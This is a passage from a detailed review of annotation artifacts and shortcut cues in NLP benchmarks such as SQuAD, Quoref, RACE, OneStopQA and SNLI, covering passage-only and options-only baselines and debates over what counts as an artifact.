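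To test the effect of a strong position cue, Ko and colleagues trained a full-input BERT model only on SQuAD items with the answer in the first sentence. Its F1 on the whole development set was 37.48, compared with 85.06 for a model trained on the same number of random items. It scored 85.81 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 on the others. After training on all of SQuAD, however, BERT scored 88.68 and 88.61 on these two groups. There is therefore no sign that SQuAD's milder imbalance inflates the full-input score, although a passage-only model may still benefit from it.

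Shuffling the sentences of the biased training passages brought F1 back up to 81.90. To measure how much a passage-only model relies on position, one could likewise train and test it on shuffled passages and compare the score with the original one. Shuffling also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, so a drop in score might not be due to position alone.

### Individual workers

A few productive workers often write most of a dataset, so their personal habits may become cues. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets that record who wrote each item: MNLI (natural language inference), OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

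Giving BERT the identity of each item's writer as input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from the text of their items. Its F1 was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers absent from the training data. They formed five groups of five less productive OpenBookQA writers, and accuracy on each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

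Geva and colleagues tested whether a drop like this occurs only because the new writers' items are harder. For each of the five most productive writers in each dataset, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's items into the training set and tested on the rest. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose quickly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points, so the model was learning the writer's habits. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Geva and colleagues recommend that test-set writers not also write training items.

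None of these datasets has a reading passage, so the results are not passage-only scores. On a span benchmark, most of a writer's style is in the wording of the question, which a passage-only model isn't given. The model could learn which phrases the writers as a group tend to choose as answers, but one writer's preferences would help only if the passage showed who wrote the item, for example because one worker wrote all the questions about film plots. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the writer's style may also show in the options, which a model has access to if it is given them with the passage.

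The same experiment would work for a passage-only baseline if the benchmark's builders published an anonymous ID for each writer. If the score stays the same on new writers, the cue comes from the passages or from something all the writers share, such as their instructions.

### Examples in the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the sample questions shown to workers with the questions the workers then wrote. For each of 14 benchmarks, they identified the most common word pattern in the samples. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions. SQuAD was not among the 14, but Rajpurkar and colleagues report that its workers also received a sample paragraph with good and bad questions.

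Quoref was among them. Its pattern is "What is the name" and close variants such as "What is the full name". This pattern appears in four of the 11 sample questions, 57% of the training questions and 60% of the development questions.

The match between the two doesn't prove that the workers copied the samples, because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small trial in which graduate students wrote questions under Quoref's instructions. The pattern appeared in 8% of the questions when the instructions had no examples and in 32% when they did. Among questions about how long events last, the share starting with "how long" was 38% without examples and 68% with them. The trial had only ten participants, but both differences are large.

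A passage-only model can learn from how the words "What is the name" affect the answers, even though it isn't given the questions. If most questions ask for a name, most answers are names, and the model can ignore other kinds of phrases in the passage. The examples in Quoref's instructions may be one reason why answering with the most frequent entity works so well on that benchmark. Rewording the questions afterwards would not remove this cue, because the answers would stay the same.

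### Items written by language models

Language models now write many multiple-choice items, and these items contain patterns too. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option items, including 16 questions on each of 30 BBC news articles. The correct answers were unevenly spread over the four letters, and nearly every model made D the correct answer too rarely. On general-knowledge questions written by Gemini 3 Pro, the four letters' shares of correct answers differed from 25% by a total of 66 percentage points, so always choosing the most common letter would be right at least 36% of the time.

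A model given the passage and options can learn which positions the correct answer tends to occupy, and so can a model given only the options. This imbalance is easy to fix. Asking for a balanced distribution nearly removed it from the reading items written by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, though smaller models did less well. Benchmark builders can also shuffle the options afterwards.

Shuffling does not change what the questions are about. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to write 20 security questions about each of three documents. Both models drew a disproportionate number of questions from the beginning and end of the text. A passage-only model could use this position cue, as it could in SQuAD. Three documents is a very small sample, but the remedy takes little effort. Chan and Chan split the document into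 segments and ask for the same number of questions about each.

The wrong options may also provide cues. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that Portuguese pupils were less drawn to the distractors in machine-written reading items than to those in human-written ones.

Language models also seem to copy their examples when they write test items, much as crowd workers do. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had language models write hypotheses for natural language inference. A BERT model trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's items correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's own. In the machine-written sets, hypotheses that began with "There" were usually entailed, perhaps because the models had copied the word from an example in the prompt. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found little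 word overlap between machine-written and human hypotheses for the same premises, so the models were not reproducing SNLI from memory.

If one language model writes a whole benchmark, the training and test items have the same writer, and a passage-only model can learn that writer's habits from a very large sample. Testing on an unseen writer then requires items from a different language model. That model should come from a different family, because Tang and colleagues found that related models have similar position habits.

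## When a high score reflects reading and not an artifact

A model that doesn't receive the question can still read the passage and compare each option with it. On some multiple-choice items, the passage supports only the correct option, so the model can find the answer by reading, without the question. A high passage-and-options score may therefore come from artifacts, reading or both. This matters for OneStopQA, a small benchmark that Berzak and colleagues built as a more careful alternative to RACE, because it does worse than RACE on the passage-and-options test.

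### The four kinds of option in OneStopQA

OneStopQA uses 30 articles from the *Guardian*, each in its original version and two simpler ones for learners of English. The articles contain 162 paragraphs with three questions each, and every question can be answered from any of the three versions of its paragraph. For each question, the annotators marked the part of the paragraph a reader must understand to answer it, which Berzak and colleagues call the critical span. They then wrote four answer options to a fixed plan. The examples here are invented and use the lighthouse passage and the question "What did Marsh do after she left the lighthouse?"

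| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Follows from the critical span, normally in different words | worked as a teacher |
| Misreading | A plausible misunderstanding of the critical span | took lessons at the village school |
| Misplaced detail | Refers to another part of the passage | lit a lamp every evening |
| Unsupported option | Plausible in itself, but has no basis in the passage | opened a bakery |

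Other rules make it harder to guess the answer from the options alone. The options should be similar in length, and preferably all alike in wording or all different. If three are alike and one stands out, each of the four kinds of option should be the odd one out equally often. The guidelines also discourage misreadings that state the opposite of the correct answer, and they exclude questions that need arithmetic, speculation or much outside knowledge.

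Berzak and colleagues then tested each question on 32 crowd workers. Each person guessed the answer, read the paragraph and answered again. If more than 60% guessed correctly before reading, the question became a candidate for revision. This pilot and the rules on wording protect against guessing without the passage. No step checked whether people could answer without seeing the question, which is easier because the passage must support the correct answer.

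### Higher accuracy without the question

Berzak and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa-large with different parts of the input missing. For OneStopQA, they trained the model first on RACE and then on some OneStopQA articles, and tested it on others. The last three columns give the percentage of OneStopQA items on which the model chose each kind of wrong option.

| Input | RACE accuracy | OneStopQA accuracy | Misreading | Misplaced detail | Unsupported option |
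|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.9 | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Question and options | 47.1 | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Passage and options | 60.8 | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| Options only | 40.0 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 24.9 |

OneStopQA's answers are harder to guess without the passage than RACE's, as intended. But given the passage and options without the question, RoBERTa scored 68.8% on OneStopQA and 60.8% on RACE. That score alone would suggest that OneStopQA has more artifacts, even though it was built more carefully.

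Berzak and colleagues think the likely reason is that OneStopQA passages always state or directly imply the correct answer, which RACE passages don't always do. Two other differences may contribute. OneStopQA's paragraphs average 112 to 139 words, depending on the version, compared with 232 for passages in the middle-school part of RACE and 354 in the high-school part, so a model has less text to compare with each option. RACE also has more faulty items. In a sample of each benchmark, three judges agreed that 18.3% of the RACE questions had no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% in OneStopQA, and a model that reads well can still fail on a faulty item.

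### Checking the options against the passage

The choice rates support the explanation that Berzak and colleagues give. RoBERTa chose the unsupported option 23.9% of the time when it had the question but no passage, which is about chance, and only 2.4% of the time when it had the passage but no question. Comparing the passage-only model with the options-only model is cleaner because the passage is the only difference, and there the rate falls from 24.9% to 2.4%. Crowd workers who hadn't seen the passage chose the unsupported options 27.5% of the time, so these options were plausible on their own, and RoBERTa must have used the text to reject them.

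This doesn't have to take much reading. A model can reject "opened a bakery" simply because nothing in the lighthouse passage is about bread or baking. Telling the correct answer from the misreading is harder, because both refer to the same words in the passage. A model can't reliably choose "worked as a teacher" over "took lessons at the village school" unless it identifies Marsh as the one who did the teaching. Given only the options, RoBERTa chose the correct answer 1.7 times as often as the misreading. With the passage, the ratio rose to 4.4.

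The passage helped less with misplaced details. RoBERTa chose them 20.4% of the time with only the options, 13.3% with the passage added, and 3.0% with the question as well. This makes sense because a misplaced detail can be true, like the one about Marsh's lamp, and then the model needs the question to rule it out.

A perfect reader who hasn't seen the question would reject every option the passage doesn't support and guess among the rest. If the misplaced detail is true, two options remain and the reader is right half the time. If it is false, only the correct answer remains. The reader would therefore score between 50% and 100%, depending on how often the misplaced details are true. RoBERTa's 68.8% is within that range, so the score is compatible with a benchmark that has no artifacts.

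Berzak and colleagues also removed the critical span from the passage but kept the question. Accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above the score with no passage at all, so the rest of the passage gave the model little help. They did not repeat this test without the question. If removing the span also lowered accuracy without the question, from 68.8% to about 35%, the model's success would clearly depend on the relevant text rather than on general features of the passage. It would also be useful to test people without the question, since the human experiments withheld only the passage.

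### Subtracting the options-only score

Subtracting the options-only score leaves 20.8 points that the passage added on RACE and 34.1 points (68.8 − 34.7) on OneStopQA. The subtraction increases OneStopQA's lead from 8.0 to 13.3 points, so cues in the options can't be the reason for its higher score. The remaining points include whatever the model achieves by checking options against the text, but also any artifact that involves both passage and options, such as correct answers that repeat more of the passage's words than distractors do.

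For OneStopQA, the 34.1 points can be broken down by type of wrong answer. RoBERTa chose the unsupported option less often by 22.5 points, the misplaced detail by 7.1 and the misreading by 4.5. About two thirds of the 34.1 points therefore come from ruling out options with no basis in the passage, which is the least demanding kind of checking. RACE's distractors aren't classified by type, so its 20.8 points can't be broken down this way.

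Simple word matching probably doesn't explain the passage-only score on OneStopQA. Berzak and colleagues tested an old baseline that finds the stretch of text sharing the most words with the question and an option. It scored 28.2%, barely above chance, even though it could see the question. Correct answers normally avoid the passage's wording, while wrong options based on misplaced details may borrow its keywords. However, RoBERTa can also recognise related words, so it might reject an unsupported option just because the passage never mentions its topic.

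The remainder also isn't the percentage of items that the model answered by reading. Suppose RoBERTa could guess an item from the style of the options and could also answer it by checking them against the text. That item counts towards the options-only score, so the subtraction removes it.

### Inferring the missing question

Options can also reveal the question. If the options for the lighthouse passage are "six months", "twelve years", "thirty years" and "a century", the question must be how long something lasted, and the passage mentions only one duration, thirty years. A model that infers the question from the options and finds the answer in the passage has done the reading that the benchmark was meant to test.

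Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do this, using four open models and three benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. The models saw only the answer options and a few worked examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest lead was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag.

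The test for question inference had two steps. The model first wrote a question that might go with the options, then answered it. As a control, the model answered a random question from the test set with the same options. Accuracy was higher with the model's own question than with the random one in 11 of 12 cases. On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method scored about as well as choosing directly from the options.

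That similarity doesn't prove that the models were inferring questions when they simply chose an option. If they were, the two methods should succeed on the same items. The methods agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Balepur and colleagues then compared the questions LLaMA inferred on ARC with the originals, for 50 items it had answered correctly and 50 it had answered wrongly. Of the 50 items answered correctly, 43 had an inferred question that at least one option could answer, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) matched the original in meaning. None of the answerable questions from the wrong cases matched. The standard for a match was generous, since the two questions only had to test the same knowledge. In one match, LLaMA had asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low,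 while the original question was about logging companies that don't plant seedlings.

Balepur and colleagues also trained T5, an older and smaller language model, on the options alone, which helps separate knowledge from artifacts. On ARC, T5 scored about the same as always choosing the most common answer letter, so the large models' success there probably came from knowledge acquired in pretraining. On HellaSwag, it scored 72.1%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so a difference in style could have given the answers away.

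### Evidence from written reasoning

Newer models can write out their reasoning, so researchers can examine more than the answer. In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues read 180 options-only reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false statements, looking for what the options had in common, guessing the question, and using shallow cues. In one example of a shallow cue, a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Only shallow cues had a statistically significant link to whether the answer was correct, and traces that used them were more often wrong.

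When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Inferring the right question seems to lead to the right answer, but a model could also pick an option for some other reason and then make up a question to fit it. If that option happens to be correct, the made-up question will tend to be close to the original.

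The traces passed three checks on whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted oddities such as duplicate options, the models either mentioned them or changed their answer. None of these checks rules out the possibility that the model chose an answer first and then made up a question to fit it. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as "soft evidence".

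Editing an item gives firmer evidence about a particular cue. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", Gemini incorrectly chose the bottle as the odd one out.

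### How BenchMarker counts shortcuts

*BenchMarker* presents a toolkit that applies this distinction. Its three models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guess does not match. For example, if the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also do so because it has worked out that the question is about recycling, which the toolkit doesn't count against the item.

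The judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, compared with 64% for a rule that never reports a shortcut. The developers then examined up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The largest change was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The models answered 83% of its items from the options alone, but only 6% still counted as shortcuts after the comparison of questions.

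The 6% may be too low. BenchMarker's search found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions instead of inferring them. The rule also accepts any matching guess, even if the model made it up after choosing an option for a shallow reason. On the other hand, ten models that had the question scored 73% on the items BenchMarker reported as shortcuts and 77% on the rest, averaged over the benchmarks. The shortcut items might be harder in other ways, but the result gives no sign that these cues inflate ordinary scores.

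All of these tests gave the models options without a reading passage, so their percentages don't apply to RACE or OneStopQA. On those benchmarks too, though, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred the question. A passage probably makes this easier, because it limits what the question can be about, but it doesn't always help. For example, the options "Edith Marsh", "Tom Reed" and "Jonas Pike" show that the question asks for a person, but the lighthouse passage supports several such questions, each with a different answer.

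BenchMarker's rule would need to change before being used on passages and options. A model can choose "worked as a teacher" without guessing the question, because it is the only option the passage supports. The rule would count this as a shortcut even though the model had read the passage. A fairer version would also edit the sentence that supports the correct answer and test whether the model's choice changes.

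### The dispute over what counts as an artifact

Researchers disagree about which cues a model can legitimately use and which are artifacts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no simple feature of the input, such as the presence of a particular word, should predict the answer by itself. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Relying on the word is useful for sorting reviews, but for testing understanding, they want the data to have as many negative reviews with the word as positive ones.

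Stated formally, the probability of each answer given a single feature should be the same for all answers. To test a dataset, let *n* be the number of times the feature occurs, *p* the observed share of those cases with a particular answer, and *p*₀ the share expected by chance. Then

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

In the thousand invented cloze items from earlier, the first name in the passage is the answer 60% of the time. With three names to choose from, *p*₀ is 1/3 and *z* is 17.9, so sampling error can't explain the pattern. By this standard, the position of the name is an artifact.

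A high *z* shows that a deviation from chance is real, but the deviation may still be small. If chance is one in three, a cue that works 37.8% of the time is three standard errors above chance with 1,000 items. With 100,000 items, a cue that works 33.8% of the time is also three standard errors above chance. Gardner and colleagues show that a bias in how people write items doesn't average out as they write more, so a large dataset will almost inevitably have features that fail the test.

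The standard is harder to apply to options. "The passage supports this option" predicts the answer, but it describes a relation between two texts and is hardly a simple feature. "The passage contains a noun from this option" is much simpler and also picks the right answer in the first version of the lighthouse item. A model could therefore choose "taught at a school" by reading or by using what Gardner and colleagues would call an artifact. They acknowledge that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

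Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. Suppose a dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the label on its own. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but would leave the model nothing to learn from. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would work.

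They also argue that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and someone who asks who the president is normally means the current one. Texts leave so much unsaid that a reader needs such default assumptions. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not rely on.

By this argument, a model that has to name someone from the lighthouse passage without seeing a question should guess "Edith Marsh", since stories often introduce their main character first. But the benchmark supplies a question that determines the answer, so this default should play no part in the test. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data. A model may benefit from learning a regularity even if that regularity makes a test item easier to answer without reading.

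Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, proposes asking whether the label would change if the feature were different. Suppose reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that single-word correlations disappear only when several probabilities balance exactly, for instance when negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences. Nearly every real dataset will have such correlations, and deciding which ones are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

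This test separates the two kinds of cue in the lighthouse items. Suppose the second sentence instead began "Tom Reed's aunt, Edith Marsh, was its first keeper". Reed would then be the first name in the passage, but the first keeper would still be Marsh, so the order of the names is a spurious cue. If the passage instead said that Marsh cooked at the school, "taught at a school" would no longer be correct, so support from the passage is a legitimate reason for choosing an option.

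Shared words are a less clear case. Replacing "school" with "bakery" in the passage would change the right answer, so the word matters. But a model that only matches words would still choose "taught at a school" if the passage said that Marsh refused to teach at the school. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features the right answer depends on are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. A model shouldn't ignore such a feature, but must interpret it together with the rest of the sentence.

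Even a legitimate cue can weaken a reading test. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) gives the example of an item that asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Readers can rule out David without the passage because it is usually a man's name. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend relying on this sort of default, and the cue also passes Eisenstein's test, since asking about Mina's brother would change the answer. But ruling out David leaves three options and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

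## When a low score leaves artifacts undetected

Kaushik and Lipton took SQuAD's low passage-only score as a sign of careful design. Feng and colleagues include this among several conclusions that can mislead, because a baseline without the question can't detect a pattern that involves both question and passage. They support the objection with two constructed datasets and an experiment on SNLI.

### Artifacts split between two inputs

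Both constructed datasets are versions of SNLI, where a model labels premise-hypothesis pairs. For the first, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" thus occurs once with each of the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A full-input model can get every item right by copying the premise, but a hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different correct answers, so it can't do better than 33%.

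A premise-only baseline would expose this trick. In the second dataset, Feng and colleagues therefore added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Only the two words together identify the label, so neither baseline can recover it.

The same construction works for a reading benchmark. Suppose the items are cloze questions with the three names from the lighthouse passage as options. Someone has added one code word to each passage (A, C or E) and one to each question (B, D or F). The nine combinations are equally common, and the rest of the text gives no clue to the answer. The table gives the correct answer for each combination.

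| | B in the question | D in the question | F in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the passage | Edith Marsh | Jonas Pike | Tom Reed |
| C in the passage | Tom Reed | Edith Marsh | Jonas Pike |
| E in the passage | Jonas Pike | Tom Reed | Edith Marsh |

Every name occurs once in each row and once in each column. A passage-only model that finds C in the passage still has three equally likely answers, so it cannot score above (1 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 33%, the chance level. The columns limit a question-only model in the same way. A full-input model can memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without using any other word.

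By the usual measures, this benchmark would look ideal. The gap between the full and passage-only models is 67 points, the largest possible with three equally common answers, and the passage-only model keeps none of the full model's lead over chance. Given the passage, the question adds log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information about the answer, also the maximum. Gardner and colleagues' single-feature test would detect no artifact either, because no code word predicts an answer by itself. These results correctly show that the answer depends on the question, but a model can use the question without understanding it.

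### One extra word on SNLI

To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with different amounts of the premise.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1 |
| Hypothesis and the last noun of the premise | 74.6 |
| Hypothesis and full premise | 88.3 |

Feng and colleagues call the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong "hard". These make up 29.9% of the test set, since that model's accuracy was 70.1%. The extra noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and 4.5 / 29.9 = 15%, so they report that the model with the noun solved 15% of the hard items.

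This is a net figure. If the model with the noun also lost 2 points on items that the hypothesis-only model got right, it must have solved 6.5 points' worth of the hard items, or 22% of them. But any two training runs disagree on some items, even with identical input, so the net gain better measures what the noun contributed.

One of the newly solved items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy smiling at the camera. BERT chose entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly chose contradiction when the word "camera" was added. Feng and colleagues looked up the training items that BERT represented most similarly to this one, and found two with premises about children smiling at cameras and hypotheses about crying. BERT had apparently learned to associate cameras with smiling.

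Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun appears useless to a person, but that is debatable for some items. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person might reasonably guess that the train is a toy, so some of the 4.5 points may come from sensible inference. Either way, the hypothesis-only baseline could not have detected the cue. The full premise adds another 13.7 points, which could come from understanding both sentences or from more complicated cues of the same kind.

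### Word overlap between question and passage

The closest equivalent in reading comprehension is to give a model the passage and only the question word, such as "who" or "when". The question word adds very little to the score. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) found that BERT-large scored 12.0 F1 on SQuAD with no question and 15.2 with the question word. On Quoref, Wu and colleagues' model trained without questions solved 21.5% of the items, and one trained with only the question words solved 23.0%.

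The other words of the question are far more useful, because many of them recur in the sentence that contains the answer. For example, the question "For how long did Marsh light the lamp?" shares four words ("for", "Marsh", "the" and "lamp") with the second sentence of the lighthouse passage, more than with any other sentence. That sentence contains only one length of time, thirty years, so a model can find the answer by counting shared words and looking for a duration, without working out what Marsh did. A passage-only model can't do this because it isn't given the question.

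Word overlap makes a benchmark easier to pass without careful reading. It isn't necessarily an annotation artifact, though, because any question about a text is likely to share some words with it.

Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on each of ten datasets, removed one kind of information from the development items, and measured how much of the score remained. The table shows the F1 on SQuAD and the average share of the original score that remained across the ten datasets.

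| Change to the items | SQuAD F1 | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 100% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 95.4% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 89.2% |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 69.6% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 78.5% |
| Words replaced by codes | 61.2 | 47.4% |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 61.6% |
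| Question removed | 12.0 | 49.5% |

The clearest evidence of a joint cue comes from an experiment in which Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in the passage and question with a code made of its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin Mary" became "noun7 noun8" in both. The numbers changed from one passage to the next, so a model could not learn what any of them meant. It could only match codes in the question with codes in the passage and use the parts of speech. After training on such items, BERT still had an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD, the benchmark on which it scored 12.0 without the question.

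The averages in the last column are less reliable because they don't allow for guessing. A model that guessed at random on RACE would keep 36% of BERT's original score. On the second version of SQuAD, BERT without the question kept 61% of its score by always replying that there was no answer. On the four span datasets without this problem, BERT kept between 61% and 68% when the words in each sentence were shuffled. But to preserve the answers on span datasets, Sugawara and colleagues shuffled runs of words as long as the answer, so an item with a three-word answer kept many three-word phrases.

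A model can succeed on an altered text without using a poor strategy. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 items each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had answered correctly, and checked whether a person could still find a reason for the answer in the altered text. With only the content words left, a person could do so for all the SQuAD items and 95% of the RACE items. With the words shuffled across the whole passage, people could solve only 30% of the RACE items, while BERT answered 75% correctly. Those items are more suspicious, although some of the cues may be in the passage and options rather than in the question.

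### Training on one sentence of Quoref

Quoref is meant to test coreference, but Wu and colleagues checked whether a model could do well on it without learning to connect expressions in different sentences. For each training question, they kept only the passage sentence most similar to it, and they dropped the item if that sentence didn't contain the answer. The trained model solved 50.7% of the items in Quoref's unaltered development set, more than twice the score of the model trained without questions.

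One of their examples asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. The passage says that Frankie "calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job". Strictly speaking, a reader has to know that "he" is Frankie, but a model can find the sentence about quitting a job and pick the name in it.

The model had the full passage in testing, so its 50.7% doesn't show that one sentence is enough to answer half of Quoref. The most similar sentence contained the answer for only 28.7% of the development items, so at least 22 of the 50.7 points came from items whose answer was not in that sentence. The model may have applied the same matching strategy to other sentences, or it may have learned to connect expressions before this training. Wu and colleagues mention the second possibility as one explanation for high scores on Quoref.

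Scores on other data make it less likely that earlier learning explains everything. Models trained the same way scored only 9.9% on questions converted from a coreference dataset and 35.4% on the student's new questions about Quoref passages. Answering the new questions required connecting expressions in different sentences, so a lower score on them is expected if many of Quoref's own questions don't require this.

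### Misleading sentences on SQuAD

A model that relies on word overlap should fail when another sentence matches the question equally well. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on 1,000 SQuAD items, a year before Kaushik and Lipton ran their passage-only baseline. They added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph, which they made in four steps:

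1. Change the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
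4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This usually produced several versions of the sentence, and Jia and Liang used the one on which the model did worst. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen version, the models' average fell to 46.6, while people's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, so the sentences rarely misled human readers.

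Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely and found that when a previously correct answer became wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models were also more likely to stay correct when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. For the strongest of the four, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Both findings fit a model that selects the sentence most similar to the question.

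This experiment shows that the models use a shortcut and that the shortcut usually works on SQuAD. A model can have an F1 of 75 or 80 on the original items without being able to tell a relevant sentence from one that merely resembles the question, because few of the paragraphs contain the latter. BERT's F1 of 68.5 with only the sentences most similar to the question also suggests that these usually contain the answer.

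Jia and Liang then trained one model on paragraphs with misleading sentences, which raised its F1 on such paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, its F1 was only 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

### Other causes of a low score

A passage-only baseline can miss a cue even if it is entirely in the passage. The model may be too weak, like the memory network on the Children's Book Test, or unable to produce many of the answers, like the passage-only QANet on DROP.

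A model can also miss a cue because its training set is too small. One remedy is to train it first on a larger benchmark of the same type, as Sugawara and colleagues did with RACE before MCTest. For a passage-only baseline, the questions would have to be removed from the larger benchmark too.

Problems in training have the same effect. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words of SQuAD passages only in testing, BERT's F1 was 35.9. After training on shuffled passages, it was 68.0, so the first score had greatly underestimated what a model could do with them. (The shuffling kept the answer intact, and the trained model may have learned to notice where it joined the shuffled words.) On RACE, training on content words alone lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.4% because the training had not converged in the allotted time. Such a drop is a warning of a training problem, since training on the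 kind of input used in the test should normally help.

Sampling error aside, a passage-only baseline's score is a lower bound on the highest score that any model could reach from the passage alone. A score of 15% therefore means that a model can get at least 15% without the question, but the other 85% of the items don't necessarily require the question, because a better model might solve some of them without it. A low score shows only that this model, trained in this way on this much data, didn't learn a rule for answering from the passage that would have scored higher.

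An upper limit on *p*\* has to come from another source, such as the ceiling for several questions about the same passage. Even a proof that *p*\* equals chance would not rule out joint cues, as the code words show.

Sugawara and colleagues apply the same one-way reasoning to single items. If a model answers an item correctly both with and without some piece of information, the item doesn't require that information. But if the model fails without it, another model might still succeed.

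### Joint cues and current models

Recent studies of long texts test whether language models still depend on word overlap. In the *NOLIMA* (2025) benchmark, the question and the relevant sentence share as few words as possible. The sentence might say that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, while the question asks who can't eat fish-based meals. A harder version asks about a particular dish, Brandade, so the model also has to know that it contains fish. In texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B was right 98.5% of the time when the question matched the sentence directly, but only 56.2% on the easier questions without such a match. GPT-4o did worse when another sentence contained a keyword from the question, much like the older models that Jia and Liang tested.

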